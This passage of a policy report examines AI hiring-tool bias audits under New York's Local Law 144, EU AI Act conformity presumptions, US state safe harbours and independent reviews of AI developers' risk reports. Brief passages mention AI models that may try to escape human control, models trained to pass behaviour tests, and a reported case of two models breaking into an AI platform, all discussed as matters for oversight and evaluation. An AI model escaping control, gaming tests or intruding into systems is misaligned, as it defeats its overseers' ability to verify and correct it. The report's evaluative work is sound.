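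- **Missing information about applicants.** The department does not allow auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex. Interviewees said that people still did so, often from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female.
- **Choice of data.** One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". The department requires an explanation of the data but does not specify which periods or regions an auditor must include.
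- **A pass mark.** Although the law has none, most of the interviewees said they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients.

The last of these is closest to the process Edelman described, since auditors and clients informally supplied a standard that the law lacked. Under that standard, a client whose tool scores 0.75 might fix it, which could help applicants, or might keep the audit private.

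One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had prompted clients to start thinking about responsible AI and to gather information about their systems in a single document. Two others found that advising companies paid better than auditing them. Eticas, an auditing firm, later automated part of the work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Eticas staff Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool that runs the tests required in New York. They also report problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data.

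### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure is a share of audits, whereas the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 is a share of individual ratios, so both can be true. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

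A low ratio does not prove discrimination either. An audit can compare 14 combinations of race and sex, some of them very small groups, and one group may have the highest rate by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio. Still, many employers published figures that could embarrass them, so some audits were more than a formality.

Missing data makes the favorable results less reassuring. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 72 of 200 women (36%) and 100 of 250 men (40%), for a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 72 of 250 (28.8%), and the ratio would fall to 0.72.

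Gerchick and her co-authors did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how much data was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unrealistic because it assumes that the missing applicants all belonged to whichever group made the result look worst. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

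The rules also let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable because small groups produce erratic results, but it often removed Indigenous applicants from the comparison.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. The rules allow an auditor to use test data when an employer lacks enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same chance of beating the median, so a large enough test would make even a badly biased tool look fair. In another audit, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

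These are the clearest cases of symbolic compliance in New York. An applicant could find an audit report with an auditor's name and a table of good ratios, although nobody had measured how the tool treated real people. Some companies also drew broad conclusions from weak evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

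Employers can also publish a misleading audit while following the rules. They may pool their data with other employers using the same tool, and an employer using it for the first time may rely entirely on other employers' data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. If a tool treated men and women equally overall across ten employers but unequally at one of them, the pooled figures would not show this.

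### What the city checked

The department relied on complaints to find violations, and it asked complainants to name the tool and its type. An applicant whose employer had sent no notice would rarely know these details. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the department had found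 one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

This is mainly weak enforcement rather than deference, since the Comptroller's main complaint was that the department overlooked employers that had published nothing. None of the studies records a court or agency treating an audit as proof that a tool was fair. If the department had accepted employers' claims to be exempt without checking how they used their tools, it would have come closer to deference, because employers would have decided whom the law covered.

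DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI conducts the audits that the law requires, so it benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement, but there are other signs of change. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has more money and staff and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a tougher approach from the Federal Trade Commission. The alert describes the department's work in general, not a case under Local Law 144. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

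Better enforcement could expose employers that hide their audits or wrongly claim to be exempt. But it could not stop an employer from using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.33, because Local Law 144 permits that as long as the employer has the audit done, publishes the result and notifies candidates. By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has expressly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

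## When do laws and regulators accept a framework or certificate as proof?

Under New York's law, an employer that publishes a favourable bias audit may use its hiring tool, but gains no protection from a discrimination claim. Other AI laws offer companies more protection. American judges came to defer to employers' procedures over decades of cases, although no statute required it. Some legislators have now written a form of deference into AI laws from the start. These laws may create a presumption of compliance, like the one that comes with the EU's harmonised standards, or a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows a named framework.

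Such a provision is not necessarily deference in Edelman's sense. Officials may have examined the framework before giving it legal weight, and authorities may remain free to check whether it worked in a particular case. Whether it is deference depends largely on what a company must show to get the protection and who may question that evidence.

| Arrangement | What the company must show | What it gains | Who may look behind it |
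|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Its system follows a standard cited in the Official Journal | A presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers | National authorities |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | It follows the Code | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | The AI Office |
| Texas's AI law | It discovered its own violation, for instance by testing or through an internal review under a recognised framework | A defence against liability | The state attorney general and the courts |
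| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | It found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed a recognised framework | A defence against liability | The state attorney general and the courts |
| California's SB 53 | It has published its own safety framework and follows it | No defence | The state attorney general |
| White House accord | It has hired an outside auditor | Nothing in law | The auditor |

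### How an authority can rebut the presumption

Article 40 of the AI Act does not explicitly say that an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity, but the presumption was already rebuttable in product law. British product regulations from 2016 state, in a provision headed *Presumption of conformity*, that it "is rebuttable".

Suppose our applicant-ranking company relies on a future harmonised standard for risk management. An authority could show that the company did not follow the standard, perhaps because it skipped some tests. It could show that the standard does not cover the duty in question, just as EN 18286 does not cover accuracy. Or it could accept that the company followed a relevant standard and show that the software still does not meet the Act's requirements.

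The last of these is by far the hardest. If the standard's bias test compared only applicants under 50, the authority would have to run its own test on older applicants, find that the software marked them down, and then argue that the Act required more than the standard did. The company would reply that it had done everything the official standard required.

Authorities will at least be able to gather evidence for such a case. The Act's chapter on market surveillance, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, lets them obtain a high-risk system's documentation and the data its provider used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code, but only if other ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

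### What happens to a system that fails, or passes and is still dangerous

Articles 79 to 82 set out what authorities can do next. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* explains that the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system if the company does too little.

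The authority must then tell the Commission and the other member states what went wrong, including whether the fault lay in a harmonised standard. Under Article 81, the Commission settles any disagreement between member states about the measure. If it upholds the measure and attributes the failure to a standard, it must start the formal objection procedure, and the standard can lose its citation as a result. A case about one hiring tool could therefore change which standards every provider of such tools can rely on.

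Article 80 covers providers that classify their own Annex III systems as not high-risk. An authority can check the classification and order the provider to meet the high-risk duties, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. Vendors sell tools that help with this classification, but a tool's finding that a system is not high-risk does not bind anybody.

Under Article 82, an authority must act against a high-risk system even if it complies with the Act, when it "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must require the company to remove the risk, and the company must correct every copy it has made available in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 82* also requires the authority to consult the relevant national body first and then inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure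 was justified.

American judges who accepted an employer's grievance procedure had no such instruction. Under Article 82, an authority could accept that our company had followed every standard and kept perfect records, and still order it to stop ranking older applicants lower. If authorities use this power, it will be very hard for a weak industry practice to become all that the law requires.

Authorities may seldom use their power to evaluate an AI system. They need a reason to do so, which rejected applicants can rarely give them, and staff who can test AI. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, no authority has had to decide whether a provider has done enough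 to comply with them.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models give better evidence of how European officials behave, because the AI Office can already enforce them. Every provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties are about as vague as those for high-risk systems, and no harmonised standard exists for them.

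The Commission filled the gap with a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. About a thousand participants could comment, including academics, campaigners and model providers. The providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

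Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only following the standard would create a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must show that it complies by some other adequate means. Treating the code and the standard differently is sensible, because a code that experts wrote in under a year, on risks that nobody yet measures well, would be a poor basis for shifting the burden of proof to the regulator.

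The Code still has some of the practical effects of a safe harbour. The Commission told companies that signatories would have less paperwork and more legal certainty, and that it would focus on whether they followed the Code. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. If officials checked only whether signatories had done what the Code describes, and never whether the risks had fallen, they would be deferring to the Code even though the Act does not require them to.

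### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly and order changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

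The AI Office quickly used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers that the Office expected providers to have drafted their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of the most advanced models also received questions about systemic risk.

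The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published summaries of their training content.

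This approach is more active than that of New York's department, which waited for complaints. But by requesting documents, a regulator learns whether a company has them and what they contain, not how its model behaves. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a finding of breach or an evaluation of a model under the new powers, so it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will investigate further when a company's documents are good.

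The Office's size may limit how often it can do this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Associated Press reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) that the Office was adding 38 people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The channel could matter more than the extra staff, because an insider can tell officials which documents not to believe. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A regulator that depends on such posts will mostly learn about the failures that companies choose to disclose.

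### Texas and Colorado

American states have come closer to a true safe harbour. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other harmful uses. A difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

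A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation itself through feedback, through adversarial testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with a recognised risk management framework. The law names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, which published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024.

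A company that adopted the NIST framework but never looked for problems would not qualify for this protection, because it would have discovered none. The protection is therefore narrower than people often suggest when they call it a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST. The discovery condition gives companies a reason to look for problems, whereas the employers in Edelman's account could benefit from a grievance procedure without looking.

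Deciding who "substantially complies" will be difficult. NIST designed its framework as voluntary guidance. It organises the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests many actions without specifying which ones are enough, so there is no definite test for a company to pass or fail. In a dispute, a court would probably hear from consultants about what companies normally do, and their answer could become the legal test. The theory of legal endogeneity describes a similar process.

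Colorado's legislators asked for more in their 2024 AI law. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. A company could defend itself by proving that it had found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it had applied to anyone, and has since revised it, so the 2024 defence shows how legislators can design a safe harbour but should not be read as current Colorado law.

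Colorado's 2024 defence gave legal weight to the same ISO standard that the European Commission later rejected, so a certificate that could have helped a company in Denver would not have helped it in Dublin. Even in Colorado, the certificate would have counted only if the company had also fixed the problem. A company that found its software was marking down older applicants and did not fix it would have had no defence, however well it managed its AI in general.

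### Companies that write their own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about how the developer is managing these risks.

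SB 53 does not treat a developer's framework as proof of safety, but it makes the promises in the framework binding, so a developer that ignores them risks a penalty. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to notify the state of critical safety incidents. But it sets no minimum level of safety, and making promises binding gives developers a reason to promise less.

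*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin said the weaker document had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when doing so was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version.

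Both men could be right. A company in a young field may need to change its methods quickly, and fining it for every departure from a detailed plan would discourage companies from writing detailed plans. But if other developers also keep their ambitious commitments in one document and their enforceable ones in another, the enforceable document will show what the law requires of them. The state would then be enforcing a standard the companies chose, though the public can at least compare the two documents.

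### Auditors before standards

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

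The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards. This may do no harm, because an audit takes time to prepare and an auditor can start by learning how a company works. But for the first month, having hired an external auditor will be almost no evidence that a company is safe. After that, how much it shows will depend largely on what the standards require the auditor to test, whether the auditor can publish a bad result, and who pays for the audit.

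In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that anybody can do such audits properly yet. She accepts that outside groups should eventually verify companies' safety claims, but says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

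Her argument is strongest for catastrophic risks and weaker for ordinary ones. An auditor can already check whether a hiring tool ranks older applicants lower. But if an auditor passed or failed a system on loss of control today, nobody would know how to verify that judgment.

### A reviewer who accepted the conclusion but not the proof

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, showed in October 2026 how an outside reviewer can avoid deferring to a developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. Its reasons were that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably limit the harm from known kinds of misalignment.

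Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

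An official who wanted only a yes or no would have recorded a yes, but how long that answer lasts depends on the reasons for it. If the models are safe because they are weak, the next, stronger model could be dangerous even if Anthropic follows the same procedures and writes an equally thorough report. If a law had accepted the August report as proof, a company could have kept using the method after the main reason it worked was gone.

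This review had two limits that a regulator should not copy. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its argument but could not look for facts it had omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but Anthropic could have blocked a harsher review without readers knowing.

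For its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed, as far as it could, what it had been unable to discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

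Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that since October six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This is much better access than Google's privacy assessor seems to have had, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A regulator with powers like the AI Office's could demand access without the company's consent.

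### Are safe harbours worth having?

The best argument for a safe harbour is certainty, which is also the main argument for harmonised standards. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a paper on the role of standards in the AI Act, explains that companies find the Act's abstract requirements hard to carry out. A known standard gives them something definite to budget for. Protection also gives companies a reason to adopt a framework they might otherwise ignore, and it saves inspectors from working out from scratch what each company should have done. Vague duties are one of the conditions that favour legal endogeneity, so a precise, well-made standard could reduce that risk.

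However, legal protection also attracts companies that want only the protection. It can keep a poor framework in use, because a company that tries a better method gives up that protection. And the people a system harms usually have no say in choosing the framework that will count against them.

An invented example shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose 200 companies sell hiring tools. A tool has a 15% chance of being unfair if its company follows a framework properly, and a 30% chance otherwise. Without a safe harbour, 80 companies follow the framework, all of them properly. With a safe harbour, 160 follow it, but 60 of them only on paper. Inspectors find and correct a third of the unfair tools among the companies they can challenge.

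| | No safe harbour | Absolute safe harbour | Rebuttable safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies following the framework properly | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Companies following it on paper only | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Companies not following it | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Unfair tools before inspection | 48 | 45 | 45 |
| Unfair tools after inspection | 32 | 41 | 30 |

Wider uptake of the framework helps applicants a little under both absolute and rebuttable safe harbours. An absolute safe harbour more than cancels this benefit, because inspectors can no longer act against the 33 unfair tools sold by companies that follow the framework. A rebuttable one keeps the benefit only if inspectors challenge those companies almost as often as before. If inspectors caught fewer than about 27% of those companies' unfair tools, instead of 33%, applicants would be better off with no safe harbour.

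Different numbers would give a different answer, and the example leaves out the money that companies and inspectors save. But it shows why the right to rebut a presumption is worth little by itself. A safe harbour is attractive partly because it lets an authority spend less time on companies that follow the rules, and an authority with few staff will be tempted to spend as little time on them as it can. Whether legislators made the presumption absolute or rebuttable could then make no difference to the people the software ranks.

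## What evidence would show the AI Act's duties turning into symbols?

The AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, and until then nobody will know how often European inspectors challenge companies that follow a standard. Legal endogeneity theory can be made to fit almost anything, so researchers should write down now what they will measure at each stage of the process and which result would count against the theory.

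### A test for each stage

| Stage | What to measure | Where the data is | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries interpret a vague duty | Whether standards and consultants' guides treat risk as harm to people or as a danger to the company | Published standards, guides, vendors' websites | Harm to people remains the main subject, and standards set requirements for how systems perform |
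| The same structures spread | How much text different companies' documents share | Vendors' templates, the EU database, technical files | Documents differ where the products' risks differ |
| Managers take over the duty | The budget of compliance staff, and how often their objections change a product | Surveys, interviews, internal release records | Objections usually lead to a change or a delay |
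| Structures stand in for results | How systems do on tests their providers could not prepare for | Independent testing | Companies with fuller compliance programmes do clearly better |
| Authorities defer | Whether officials examine how well a structure works | Enforcement decisions, court judgments | Officials often test systems, and reject good paperwork when a test goes badly |

Researchers could study wording by collecting 100 guides to Article 9 written by consultants each year and having two people classify every passage about risk. The categories would be harm to people, such as software rejecting qualified older applicants, and risk to the company, such as fines. If the share of passages about harm to people fell from 60% in 2026 to 30% in 2031, that would suggest managerialisation. It would be weak evidence by itself, because a consultant may mention fines to get an executive's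 attention and then give good advice on testing.

For standards, the mandatory requirements are more useful to examine. Coders could take every sentence containing "shall" and record whether a provider can satisfy it with a document or only if the system produces a certain result. Having few requirements about results would be normal for EN 18286 but worrying for the risk management standard.

Software can measure how much text companies' documents have in common. One method splits each document into overlapping runs of eight words, then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the total number of distinct runs across both. If two companies' plans for monitoring their systems after sale contain 1,000 distinct runs each and share 600, the score is 600 ÷ 1,400, or 43%.

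Researchers comparing the wording of providers' monitoring plans would first have to remove official text. Legislators dropped a compulsory template for these plans in 2026, partly so that providers could tailor them, and the European Union's amending regulation now requires the Commission to publish a voluntary one by September 2027. A company that copies that template is following official advice. Some of the remaining overlap will also be harmless, since two hiring tools have similar risks. But if the plans for a hiring tool and a credit-scoring tool list the same risks in the same words, at least one provider has probably not thought hard about its product.

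Researchers can measure compliance staff's power by counting how often they objected to a release and recording what managers did about it, much as Ahlawat and colleagues suggested counting the updates that exceed a bias limit. This is a better measure than budgets, because a company can employ a lot of people to write documents. A company that has never blocked a release might have excellent products or powerless staff. If objections become rarer over time, researchers should also ask why, since staff who are always overruled may stop objecting.

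Independent tests matter most, because only they show how systems treat people. Reports of serious incidents are weaker evidence, though they may be easier to obtain. Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, and the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But a provider has to notice the breach first, and a rise in reports could mean either that more harm is occurring or that providers are reporting it more honestly.

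No single row of the table is enough to show harmful endogeneity. Researchers would need to find both bad test results and deference, and to show that the practice was common before officials accepted it. If officials demanded it first, companies were only following their instructions.

### What outsiders will be able to see

The main public source of evidence will be an EU database of Annex III systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the public must be able to search the database easily, except for a closed section on police and immigration systems. Providers enter their own systems, but public bodies are the only deployers that make entries, so the database will not show which private employers use a particular hiring tool.

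The database will also include systems that their providers placed within an Annex III area but decided were not high-risk. Outsiders will be able to count these decisions but may struggle to assess them, because the 2026 amendment reduced the information these providers have to enter. The providers must still write down their reasons and show them to an authority that asks.

Harmonised standards will be available once the Commission cites them. The AI Office must publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, with the names of the parties and any penalties. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools. Member states must report their fines and related court cases to the Commission each year, but public access to the reasoning behind national decisions may vary by country.

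Only the authorities can demand a provider's technical documentation and its training and testing data, and they must keep confidential information secret. Under the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they may also request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules protect companies and the people described in their data, but a researcher who gets permission to study an authority's files in 2035 may find that the most useful ones have been deleted.

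Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can obtain a provider's documents through the supervising authority. If the documents do not settle whether the system broke the law, these bodies can ask for a test, which the authority must organise. The tests could produce unusually good evidence, because counting how often they contradicted the documents would show how far officials can trust the paperwork.

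In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) propose that companies and authorities make more of this information usable by recording what they learn in open, machine-readable formats and sharing confidential material under controlled access. Independent researchers could then compare, for example, the thresholds that different providers use to test for harm. Lewis and colleagues mainly want to help everybody learn how to apply the Act, but the same data would show whether providers' thresholds were strict, lax or copied from one another.

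### Four other explanations

Suppose that in 2031 our applicant-ranking company has a perfect compliance file, but its software still ranks older applicants lower. Legal endogeneity could explain this, but so could four better-known processes.

| Explanation | What researchers would find |
|---|---|
| Lobbying before the law passed | The text permits the practice, and earlier drafts did not |
| Plain non-compliance | The company broke the duty even as its own industry understood it |
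| Weak enforcement | No authority ever examined the software |
| Legitimate specification | Officials examined a standard before accepting it, and systems that follow it do better on independent tests |
| Legal endogeneity | An authority examined the company and accepted a common practice as sufficient, without checking whether it worked |

Researchers can identify lobbying by asking whether the text of the law changed or only its interpretation. The softened AI literacy duty is a useful test case because legislators openly rewrote the text. In the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, they attribute the change to stakeholders' experience and the burden on smaller companies. They do not argue that the courses companies had bought were good enough. The change therefore looks more like ordinary persuasion of legislators than endogeneity. It also shows that lobbying can continue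 after a law has passed, so researchers should compare amendments as well as early drafts.

Plain non-compliance is easier to recognise, for instance when a company's file describes an age-bias test that nobody ran. A company can also avoid a duty lawfully. Yew and colleagues give the example of a car that Chrysler designed in 2001 to count as a light truck, so that less burdensome American environmental rules would apply. Under the AI Act, an authority could determine whether the law allowed such a move by reviewing how the company classified its system.

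Weak enforcement and deference can look identical from outside, since the software stays on sale in both cases. New York's audit law suffered mostly from weak enforcement, because the department rarely looked for violations. In the EU, researchers could compare how different countries treat the same product, using the reports member states must make every two years on their authorities' money and staff. If well-staffed authorities order our company to fix its software and understaffed ones never examine it, the problem is weak enforcement. If the well-staffed ones read the file and close the case, deference is the better explanation.

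Legitimate specification is the hardest to separate from endogeneity, because in both processes private experts fill in a vague duty and officials accept the result. Showing that industry wrote the standard is not enough to tell them apart. Researchers would also have to find out whether officials compared the standard with the law's purpose, as the Commission did before it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, and whether the standard improved how systems behave. If hiring tools that follow a standard treat older applicants more fairly, the standard is useful regardless of who wrote it. If officials accepted the standard after examining it carefully and the tools did not improve, the officials made a mistake but did not simply defer to industry.

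### Coding enforcement decisions

Edelman, Krieger and their colleagues sorted American court opinions by whether judges referred to a structure, treated it as relevant or deferred to it. Researchers could sort decisions under the AI Act in the same way.

| Code | What a decision about our company might contain |
|---|---|
| Reference | It mentions that the company has a certificate for EN 18286 |
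| Relevance | It counts the certificate as evidence of orderly testing, then examines the test results |
| Deference | It concludes from the certificate that the remaining risk to older applicants is acceptable, without examining any results |

The American method needs two changes. Coders must record which duty each structure supports, because an authority is not deferring when it accepts a complete file as meeting the duty to keep one. They should also treat harmonised standards separately, since the Act itself creates a presumption of conformity for systems that follow them. In those cases, coders should note whether the authority checked that the provider had followed the standard, and whether it considered its power to act against a system that complies but is still dangerous.

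Two people should code each decision independently, and researchers should adjust the reported agreement for chance. If each coder finds deference in 20% of decisions, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 90% would then be about 69% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is decent but much less impressive than 90% sounds.

The theory would be in doubt if officials examined results in most decisions, and if the share of decisions in which they deferred to compliance structures stayed low as certificates became common. A rise in that share would support the theory, especially if the authorities' own tests had shown that the structures did not work.

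Finding the decisions will take some effort. In Ireland alone, Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies that supervise products under the older laws on which the Act builds, and nine bodies that protect fundamental rights. They suggest a single catalogue of opinions on AI and fundamental rights from courts, national authorities and the AI Office. This would save researchers much of the searching and help authorities notice when they disagree.

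The main flaw in this design is that deference may leave no decision to code. An inspector who reads an impressive file and moves on may write nothing. The AI Office is a partial exception. When it finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, it must close the proceeding with a formal decision, and its duty to publish seems to cover these decisions too. But it has to publish only a decision's main content, and a short summary could make a careful examination look like deference.

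National authorities could largely fix this by logging, for each company they review, which documents they read, whether anyone tested the system and why they closed the case. They could publish the totals without naming any company.

### Testing certified and uncertified systems

Researchers could run the same hidden test on certified and uncertified systems to see whether certification is related to how a system behaves, which decisions cannot show. For hiring tools, they could use 1,000 matched pairs of applications and count a tool as failing if it ranked the older applicant lower in more than 550 pairs. A tool with no age bias would fail by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

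That limit would be the researchers' choice, not a legal definition of fairness. They should publish the size of each tool's gap so that readers can apply a stricter or looser limit.

The number of systems they need depends on the difference they hope to detect. Suppose 20% of certified systems and 30% of uncertified ones would fail. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (called power) of detecting one that does. The number of systems needed in each group is then:

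n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power, and the 0.25 is the average of the two failure rates. The study therefore needs about 586 systems in all, and Europe may not have that many comparable hiring tools on sale. With only 50 systems per group, it would miss the difference about four times in five. To detect a smaller difference, 20% against 25%, it would need nearly 1,100 per group. Researchers could use fewer systems if they compared the average size of the gap instead of counting passes and failures.

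The main flaw in comparing certified and uncertified companies is that safer companies may be more likely to choose certification. Suppose certification has no effect on failure rates, and careful companies' tools fail 10% of the time while other companies' tools fail 40% of the time. If two-thirds of certified companies are careful, but only one-third of uncertified ones are, the two groups' failure rates will be 20% and 30%. A certifier could truthfully advertise that its clients' tools fail a third less often, even though certification did not cause the difference.

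If careful companies were keener to get certificates, but certified systems still failed as often as uncertified ones, it would be hard to argue that the certificate meant much. That argument would be easier to make if companies with doubtful products had bought certificates to reassure their customers. To measure the effect of certification itself, researchers could offer free certification to a random half of the companies that wanted it, and test both halves' systems a year later.

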